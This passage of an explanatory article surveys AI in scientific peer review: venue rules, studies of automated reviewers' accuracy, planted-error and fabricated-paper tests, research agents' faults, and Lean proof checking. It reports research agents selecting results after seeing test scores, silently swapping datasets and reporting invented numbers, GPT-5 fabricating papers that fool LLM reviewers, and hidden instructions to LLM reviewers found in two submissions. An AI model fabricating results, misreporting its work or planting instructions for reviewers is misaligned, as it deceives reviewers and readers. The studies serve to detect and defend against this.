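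No human expert read the 174 papers that the LLMs eliminated, so the conference's results don't show whether any of those papers were good. The human experts found weaknesses in the papers that got through. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, 2025).

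The organisers also used software to search the web for every reference. It found matches for all the references in 111 papers (44%). The other 56% each had at least one reference that the software could not verify. Some of these references may be real, since similar software at ICLR 2026 raised many false alarms. A second check found hidden instructions to the LLM reviewers in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

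Submitting authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of the complete submissions and 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers had more human involvement. But 14.9% is only about seven papers, and both percentages rely on the submitting authors' own estimates.

### What reviewers may do with an LLM

Kim and colleagues also compared the rules for reviewers at conferences and journals in the 2025–2026 review cycles. Every venue expected reviewers to form their own judgement and answer for what they wrote, but the venues disagreed about how much help an LLM could give:

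| Rule for reviewers | Examples |
|---|---|
| No LLM use | ICML 2025, and the computer vision conferences CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 |
| Help with language only | *Nature*, *PNAS*, and computing conferences such as CHI and FAccT |
| Help with background or concepts as well | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
| No specific bans, but reviewers must disclose use and take responsibility | ICLR 2026, and the language modelling conference COLM 2026 |

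Venues also differ on confidentiality. *Nature* lets reviewers put a manuscript into an LLM if the tool is secure and private, but conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery forbid it. ICLR 2026 has the most permissive rule, but Emi notes that a reviewer there who had an LLM write a whole review might still breach the code of ethics, both by passing off the LLM's opinion as their own and by breaking confidentiality.

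Several venues have followed AAAI and now run an automated reviewer. Since July 2026, TMLR, a machine learning journal, has given every submission one AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review assesses only whether the work is sound, leaving out novelty and significance, the judgements that people at AAAI-26 trusted least. AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 scheduled an AI review to be released to authors with the human ones in November 2026. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is more cautious and shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have answered the human reviewers. When Kim and colleagues asked at ICML about a pilot like AAAI's, 53.9% of respondents supported some version, but most of those wanted it to be opt-in for authors, and 29.9% opposed the idea.

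NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 that could avoid some of ICML's difficulties. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work unassisted, to use an LLM freely inside the reviewing website, or to use it there with structured guidance. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewers and the LLM, so they can see what reviewers asked for, which ICML had to infer from a survey and a detector. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. However, reviewers in the unassisted group could still open an LLM in another window. NeurIPS has published the design but not yet the results.

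An LLM is also the first reader of many papers. In September 2026, ICLR offered authors free feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before the submission deadline. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) say in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers never see this feedback. When ICML offered the same tool, 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google helped write the announcement, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. If the figure is roughly right, automated feedback is removing some errors before reviewers see the papers.

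### What authors may do with an LLM

Most venues other than Agents4Science still don't accept an AI system as an author, but their rules on AI-written text vary more. ICLR (2025) allowed authors to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned LLM-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026).

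The strictest recent enforcement of limits on AI writing came from the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The track's chairs argued that AI prose can differ from what its authors meant, and that reviewers have to do the work of checking it. They ran Pangram's AI-detection software on the 969 submissions, and it flagged every passage in 28.2% of them.

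The software normally judges passages of 250 to 350 words, so a few AI-written sentences might get a whole passage flagged. The chairs therefore switched to passages of about 100 words. With shorter passages, the share of papers that had at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs also had an LLM edit or write short extracts in a dozen ways. The software flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted kinds of editing. That is reassuring, though the test used only ten extracts.

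The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright. In 77 of these, the software had flagged at least 90% of the passages. The chairs rejected the others on a lower score plus further evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. For another 123 papers (12.7%), they asked the authors to prove their own involvement with a version history that showed the paper's substance before any AI editing.

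This rule covers only the writing. The chairs explicitly allowed AI tools in the research behind a paper, so a person could comply by rewriting an AI system's argument in their own words. An author who did all the thinking but let an LLM draft the text would break the rule.

Other editors are trying to find out whether authors know what is in their papers. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfinished results, including some that describe their own numbers as simulated or predicted and call for real measurements before submission. Shah cautions that this doesn't establish AI involvement or intent to deceive. It does suggest that nobody read those papers carefully before submitting them. As an editor-in-chief of TMLR, Shah also invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for desk rejection, and most could not answer basic or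 technical questions about their own work. This is weak evidence about submissions in general, because the sample was small and included only papers that an editor already planned to reject.

STOC is adding a similar test to its rules for 2027. Its organisers worry that AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them. They will limit each author to five submissions, show reviewers the authors' names, and require a video, because they want speakers who understand their results. They will also post every submission publicly, so reviewers can put a paper into an LLM without breaching confidentiality.

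## Do automated reviewers reach the same verdicts as human reviewers?

The strongest claim that automated reviewers reach the same verdicts as human reviewers is about the Automated Reviewer, the last component of The AI Scientist. It runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and combines five of its own reviews into one decision to accept or reject a paper.

Lu and colleagues compared the decisions of an automated reviewer based on o4-mini with ICLR's decisions on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a second set from 2025. OpenAI finished training o4-mini before the 2025 decisions came out, so the model could not have memorised them. The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the 2025 ones, which suggests that memorised outcomes helped only a little. For a human benchmark, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same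 papers. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and found that the other committee's balanced accuracy was also 66%.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

In this comparison, a "good" paper is simply one that the reference committee accepted, and a "bad" paper is one it rejected.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
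| Bad papers wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Good papers wrongly rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |

The human committee accepted 48% of good papers and rejected 83% of bad ones, for an average of 65.5%. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of good papers and rejected 48% of bad ones, for the same average. This average, called balanced accuracy, weights the two kinds of error equally, so a strict reviewer and a lenient one can receive the same score.

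Lu and colleagues also ran a significance test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer was 66.0% accurate and people were 66.3% accurate. Ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same when half the papers are good, so this test could not reveal the difference either. ICLR accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, and the error rates imply that the Automated Reviewer accepted about 66% of them.

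Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks also use different papers. They note that ICLR is the only main machine learning conference to release all its decisions, while the only modern experiment with two committees took place at NeurIPS.

### When most submissions are weak

Which error matters more depends on how many good papers a venue receives. Let g be the share of submissions that are good, h the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts, and f the share of bad papers that it accepts. Then:

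Share of accepted papers that are good = g·h / (g·h + (1 − g)·f)

Suppose 32% of submissions are good, which is the acceptance rate of ICLR's main conference in 2025. For the human committee, the share is 0.32 × 0.48 / (0.32 × 0.48 + 0.68 × 0.17), or about 57%. The next table applies the same calculation to 1,000 submissions, using the Automated Reviewer's error rates on 2025 papers:

| Good submissions | Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
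|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Human committee | 154 | 116 | 57% |
| 32% | Automated Reviewer | 266 | 354 | 43% |
| 5% | Human committee | 24 | 162 | 13% |
| 5% | Automated Reviewer | 42 | 494 | 8% |

If research agents submitted so many weak papers to a venue that only 5% of submissions were good, neither the human committee nor the Automated Reviewer would filter them well. Of every 100 weak papers, the committee would accept about 17 and the Automated Reviewer about 52. But the Automated Reviewer would also accept most of the good papers that the committee rejected, so it could be the better choice for a first screening if people then read everything it accepted.

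This calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant as submissions get worse. They could fall if the new papers were obviously bad, or rise if the papers were polished enough to hide their faults.

The Automated Reviewer's leniency may also be easy to correct. If the perceived quality of good and bad papers follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the error rates of the human committee and the Automated Reviewer both imply that the curves are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. The two would then separate good papers from bad equally well but use different cutoffs. A stricter cutoff would give the Automated Reviewer the committee's error rates, though the main comparison does not include one.

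### A correlation of 0.15 at ICLR 2026

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found little agreement between automated and human reviewers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, using a prompt adapted from Agents4Science that called for "incredibly high standards". GPT-5.1 still gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Across both models, the correlation with individual human scores was only 0.15.

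The human reviewers' scores for these 60 papers correlated with one another at only 0.14, compared with 0.18 across the whole conference. With scores this noisy, even a perfect judge would correlate with a single reviewer at only about 0.42. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26, while Claude's 0.12 was not clearly different from zero. In this small sample, the two models together agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did. The models' inflated average scores are stronger evidence against them than these low correlations.

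Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predict acceptance. They measured this with AUC (the area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. They used reviews that people had submitted to ICLR and separated out those that Pangram's software had flagged as fully AI-written. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

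Part of this gap arises because a typical paper had more human reviews than AI-written ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the AUC was 0.798 for human reviews and 0.751 for AI-written ones. Area chairs also read these reviews before deciding, so both sets of scores influenced the decisions they were supposed to predict. If area chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, the human scores would predict decisions better even if they were no better as judgements of the papers. The people who submitted the AI-written reviews may also have changed the scores.

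### Inflated and compressed scores

Many LLMs score papers more generously than human reviewers do, but some are harsher. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers on average, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower.

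If a model's scores are only inflated, they are easy to correct by subtracting the average excess. Compressed scores are harder to correct because a model that gives almost every paper the same score has not distinguished strong papers from weak ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports an extreme case with two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejects, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts. Given only the text, both models' scores averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

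A model that scores most papers within a narrow, high range can look like a good judge of strong papers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models. Their scores differed from human scores by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people rated 0 to 3, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated 7 to 10. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, so they would have been close to the human score on any paper that people liked, whether or not they could distinguish it from a weak one.

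Counting near-misses as agreement creates a similar problem, because reviewers can give close scores while barely agreeing on which papers are better. In *DeepInstructor* (2026), scores from 112,001 pairs of human reviewers had a rank correlation of only 0.18, yet 80% of the pairs were within two points of each other. About 87% of the human ratings that *PRAIB* (2026) uses as its baseline lie between 3 and 7, and a program that gave every paper a 5 without reading it would be within two points of all those ratings.

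### Ordering papers and placing the cutoff

An automated reviewer can rank papers sensibly and still make poor decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that a GPT model's scores for 50 ICLR 2026 papers had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score for each paper, but the model's scores averaged 6.8, while human scores averaged 4.3.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to rank papers and to reject those below a cutoff. They gave the model the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 submissions. In one method, it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In the other, it repeatedly chose the better of two papers, and a chess-style rating system converted these choices into ratings. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well,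 with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with human scores. But with the cutoff at 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that people had scored below it, while pairwise comparison rejected 66.4%.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, moving each method's cutoff until it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. Direct scoring now agreed with people slightly better than the chess-style method did, so its earlier failure came mostly from where its scores fell on the scale. But neither method was more accurate than rejecting every paper. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, so these results provide little evidence of what current models can do, but a badly placed cutoff would distort any model's decisions.

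The effect also appears with a stronger model. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a specialised reviewing system with a short prompt that asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score out of 100. With a cutoff of 60, the specialised system accepted almost everything and had a balanced accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 72.0% for the short prompt.

Changing the prompt can change whether an automated reviewer scores papers higher or lower than people do. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tests five models with a standard prompt and a strict one. With the standard prompt, all five scored papers higher than people did, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on average. With the strict prompt, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored them lower than people did, while a Gemini model still scored them about 1.7 points higher. A study that uses a single prompt therefore cannot show that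 LLMs in general inflate scores.

### Different samples and different targets

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Baumann and colleagues' 0.15 is a correlation with individual reviewers, while the 0.62 is a correlation with an average of several, which is less noisy. If GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 with individual reviewers were recalculated against the average of four, it would rise to about 0.42 without any change in the model's scores.

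Measured agreement also depends on which papers are chosen. Huang and Zhou's 232 papers covered most of the quality range evenly, which makes ranking easier because many pairs differ greatly in quality. On the full set of submissions, where most papers are close to the acceptance threshold, the rank correlation for direct scoring fell from 0.42 to 0.20.

Studies that predict conference decisions usually give human scores an advantage, because area chairs used those scores to decide. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The human scores separated papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but none of the models' scores did. However, the human scores had helped select the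 talks, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that a second committee would have chosen mostly different papers for the top slots.

A fairer test uses AI scores that played no part in the human decision. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, and report in *Style over Substance?* that it predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71. For *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee finance papers presented at two major meetings in 2024. Papers it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. Its judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict publication, but its judgements of originality and significance did not.

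General-purpose models may also be unfamiliar with a venue's standards. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models directly on accept-or-reject decisions, and the trained models predicted decisions better than leading GPT and Gemini models.

An automated reviewer can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that complaints about missing comparisons with existing methods were more common in LLM reviews, while complaints about computing costs were more common in human ones. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' decisions did not consistently follow from their written criticisms, though its main analysis used a small, older model.

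### Results from late 2026

The most recent models can agree with human reviewers more closely than those reviewers agree with one another. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a correlation with human reviewers of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.23 for a single human reviewer. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures are 0.32 and 0.14.

The models predicted acceptance better when they estimated what percentage of submissions a paper would beat (AUCs of 0.66 to 0.72) than when they rated the paper (0.49 to 0.51, no better than chance). However, the percentile estimates were not always stable. When the models were asked in a fresh session for the percentile without a full review, Opus 5.5's new estimates correlated with its original ones at 0.90, but GPT-6 Astra's correlated at only 0.54.

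Model updates can also change the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave favourable verdicts to 82% of about two dozen papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, gave favourable verdicts to 12% of the same papers, while 31% of the human reviews were favourable. Yet the two models ranked the papers about equally well, judging by their rank correlations with the average of three human reviewers (0.44 and 0.43). A conference that followed these verdicts and switched from the first model to the second would have gone from accepting most of the papers to rejecting most of them.

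## Can automated reviewers tell sound research from unsound?

Agreement with human reviewers doesn't show that an automated reviewer can catch errors, because human reviewers miss them too, as they did with The AI Scientist's workshop paper. Researchers therefore need to test automated reviewers on work whose errors are already known. They plant errors in good papers, fabricate whole papers, or watch research agents do tasks where bad practice leaves evidence.

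### Planting errors in published papers

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 review system by planting errors in 120 papers. They made 783 altered versions, each with one flaw, such as a missing comparison with an existing method or a misinterpretation of the data. They then compared the system's five-pass reviews of these versions with reviews from a single prompt.

| Type of flaw | Number planted | Caught by a single prompt | Caught by the AAAI-26 system |
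|---|---|---|---|
| Story (framing and main claim) | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

Splitting the review into passes helped most with judging the story, that is, whether the evidence supports the paper's main claim. It helped less with correctness, where a single prompt already caught most of the flaws.

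Some of the misses may not be failures, because two people who independently inspected 35 of the planted flaws agreed that only 22 were errors a reviewer should raise. They agreed on six of the seven correctness flaws but only three of seven each for significance and presentation, so the low scores on those two types are hard to interpret. The test also counts only the planted flaws that a review catches, so a review that complained about everything would do well, and people at AAAI-26 did find that the AI reviews dwelt on minor issues.

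Son and colleagues (2025) built a more natural benchmark, called SPOT, from real errors that researchers had reported in their own published papers. They found that the LLMs of the time struggled to identify these errors reliably.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) was tested in a different way, by having authors judge its criticisms of their own unpublished work. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that PAT gave feedback on about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey. Of the respondents whose papers had experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Authors are well placed to tell whether a criticism is right, and few would run an experiment just before a deadline without a reason. But a survey can't measure how many errors PAT missed, because the authors didn't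 know about them either.

### Breaking a paper's reasoning

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) measured how the whole review changed when they broke a paper's logic, because a review can mention a flaw without becoming more negative about the paper.

One study treats an empirical paper as a chain of support. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. An LLM traced this chain in nearly 150 papers, broke one link at a time, and edited the text to match. One paper claimed to outperform text-only systems and earlier speech systems, and the LLM changed this to "all existing models". In another, it added a claim of a 7% improvement that no experiment had shown. In a third, it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which weakened the support for the paper's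 conclusion.

Dycke and Gurevych edited papers to break their logic. They also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving tables to the end, to see how much reviews change when the science stays the same. If an automated reviewer noticed the broken logic, its review should contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements and a lower score. They found that breaking the logic had no significant effect on the reviews.

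Differences in the tests and systems may explain why this result seems to conflict with the AAAI-26 benchmark, in which the system caught about three quarters of the correctness flaws. Biswas and colleagues counted a success whenever the review named the planted flaw. A reviewer that added the flaw to a long list of weaknesses but was otherwise just as positive would pass their test and could fail Dycke and Gurevych's. The AAAI-26 system could also run code to check the mathematics, and some of Dycke and Gurevych's edits are subtle enough that a human reviewer might miss them too.

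### Fabricated papers that won acceptance

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could get papers accepted without doing any research. GPT-5 took a topic, invented results, drew figures from them and wrote a paper. It used five kinds of manipulation, separately or all together. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper without being able to run code or search the literature.

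Jiang and colleagues averaged the panel's three scores and used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two cutoffs for acceptance. A cutoff of 7 brought the panel's acceptance rate for real papers as close as possible to the conference's own 32%. The looser cutoff, 6.67, was the lowest score for which real papers scoring at or above it had an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by people.

| Manipulation | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | A reviewer raised an integrity concern |
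|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choosing favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adding impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishing the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hiding a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter cutoff, the panel accepted fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements about twice as often as real submissions.

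The reviewers often raised an integrity concern about a paper and still gave it an accepting score. The model o3 raised most of the concerns, and it gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the manipulation. For o4-mini the share was between 50% and 100%, but it flagged so few papers that these percentages are based on only a handful of cases.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns more than they think critically. Another, simpler cause may be that nothing in the procedure tied a model's score to its concerns about fabrication. A model could list possible fabrication as one weakness among several and then choose a score that reflected the paper's apparent strengths. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference reject any flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrules the flag.

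That rule would work only if the flags were accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 papers, half real and half fabricated, by telling the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication. The share of papers that drew at least one integrity warning rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. These rates combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show which kind benefited. With this instruction, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, so a conference that followed its flags would have turned away many honest authors. When its only task was to detect fabrication, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. The other two models were close to guessing.

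The study had no human panel, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. The three reviewing models are also old. A newer model might flag implausible gains more often, but if a fabricator keeps all the numbers consistent and the improvements modest, the manuscript may contain nothing for any reader to catch.

### Faults that never reach the manuscript

A research agent can also produce unsound papers when nobody has told it to deceive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Beel and colleagues' evaluation of The AI Scientist, in which coding errors ruined five of twelve experiments. Four of the seven papers from the remaining experiments contained incorrect or invented numbers.

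Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for faults that a reader would find harder to notice. They tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, on the invented task of learning a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into two classes. The task was not on the internet, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. Their 2025 preprint, which has the same main title but a different subtitle, describes the experiments in full.

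To study how the agents choose benchmarks, the team asked them to pick four from 20 datasets of increasing difficulty with meaningless names. When Agent Laboratory made a selection, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever they were. The AI Scientist chose evenly across difficulty levels until the team showed it the best existing score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18% to 47%.

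The team tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training, by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the agents. Without leakage, a method could then score no more than about 80% or 70%. The team did not catch either agent training on the test data. But The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, because it had replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of the data provided. Some of the papers did not mention this.

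The team also gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy, to see whether they would report only the one that gave the better result. The team found no sign that they did. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist often substituted a measure of its own.

The clearest fault was selecting results after seeing the test scores. Researchers are supposed to choose their method using training and validation data, then run it on the test data once. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection step five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

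This kind of selection inflates results even if every number is genuine. Suppose five versions of a method are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest score among the five will be about 1.2 points above their true accuracy. With twenty versions, it will be about 1.9 points above.

A paper that reports only the best of several experiments can be word-for-word identical to one that reports the only experiment run. A paper can also describe a proper split between training and test data when the code mixes them, and a reader has no reason to doubt the description.

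To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues assembled research projects with and without each fault and had an LLM judge whether the fault was present. Half the projects had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the manuscript alone, the LLM was right 53.7% of the time. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 81.5% of the time. The preprint's totals were slightly lower (51.4% and 74.0%), but it breaks them down by fault:

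| Fault | Manuscript alone | Manuscript, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results selected afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The extra material helped most with data leakage, which shows up directly in the code. However, leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the team added them by hand. The LLM was also told which fault to look for.

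False alarms would also be a problem in practice. In the preprint, the LLM with full access caught 78% of the faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones. If only one paper in ten had a given fault, about 22 of every 100 flagged papers would really have it. A person could use this kind of audit to decide where to look, but it isn't accurate enough to justify rejecting papers.

### Proof checkers in mathematics

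A complete mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, whereas a paper can only report an experiment. Proofs written in ordinary prose are still difficult to check, as the fabricated papers with a hidden gap showed, but a proof checker removes most of that difficulty.

Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and previously checked theorems. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds and whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An author can skip a difficult step by marking it as unfinished or by adding the missing claim as an axiom, but Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so these shortcuts are easy to find.

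In work released on October 26, 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof.

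For a result like this, people no longer need to check the proof line by line, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean takes the definitions of 3-SAT and running time as given. If a careless author counted any multiplication as one step, however long the numbers, an algorithm could pack a huge computation into a few operations on gigantic numbers. It would appear to solve 3-SAT quickly, although no real computer could run it that fast. Lean would accept the proof because the theorem does follow from that definition. An expert in the field therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

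Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. It would verify a fact about two arbitrary hundred-digit numbers in the same way. The refutation matters because so much other work relied on the hypothesis, and a person has to know that work to see this. Fortnow notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These did not make the result more certain, because Lean had already verified the original proof, but a simpler proof makes it easier for people to understand why the result is true.

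### Checking more than the manuscript

Most machine learning papers make claims about experiments, which Lean cannot verify. *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage for checking these claims, between desk rejection and human review. LLM agents would check whether the submitted code runs, write their own version of the method from the paper's description, and try to reproduce the reported numbers with both. Reviewers would receive a report on any differences. Other agents would check whether each cited work supports the claim it is cited for. People would still judge novelty and significance.

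Rerunning a paper's code would make it harder for a system like BadScientist to pass review, because its invented numbers come from no experiment. But rerunning the code would not expose the faults that Luo and colleagues found, such as a contaminated test set or unreported experiments with worse results. To detect those, an automated reviewer has to read the code as well as run it, and needs a record of every run, including discarded ones.

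Current evidence supports using automated reviewers for checks they can settle from the material provided: whether a formal proof is valid, whether an equation or comparison in the paper is wrong, and, with access to the code and logs, whether the experiment matches its description. It doesn't support letting them decide how much a fault should count against a paper, because their scores often failed to reflect faults that were present, even ones they had identified themselves.

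Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. Authors could edit a log before submitting it, as the team did when it planted cases of data leakage, so a venue would need a way to confirm that the log is unedited. Few human researchers write down every failed attempt, but a research agent can record each step automatically, so the requirement would add little work for honest authors.

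## Who can judge whether AI-produced work is new?

With the code and logs, a reviewer can often determine whether an experiment matches its description. But nothing submitted with a paper can establish that the work is new, because that depends on everything anyone has already written. A reviewer can show that a paper isn't new by finding one earlier paper with the same idea, but nobody can read enough to prove that it is new. When reviewers call a paper novel, they usually mean that they don't know of anything like it.

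Experts also disagree about novelty. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* that even reviewers who reach the same conclusion may have different reasons and evidence for it. Schopf and Färber left the most disputed papers out of their RINoBench benchmark. They cite research in which experts could often tell when two ideas were similar but struggled to explain what made an idea new, so someone who is good at recognizing similarity may still be poor at judging novelty.

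### Grant evaluators marked down the most novel proposals

Experts don't necessarily reward new ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examines a grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases, and the organisers randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 evaluators. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, and scored each one from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on disease care, patients or research.

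To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, about twelve on average. They calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science research, and ranked the proposals by that share. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the author's record and features such as length. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this difference. At the low end of the scale, scores rose with novelty.

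The organisers assigned evaluators to proposals at random but could not randomise how novel a proposal was, so the penalty for novelty is an association, based on 689 evaluator-proposal pairs. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less likely to succeed. The evidence that evaluators were harsher on work close to their own is firmer because of the random assignment. Evaluators furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than those closest to it, possibly because specialists notice more flaws. The penalty for novelty did not depend on how close evaluators were to the subject, so choosing evaluators from other fields would probably not remove it.

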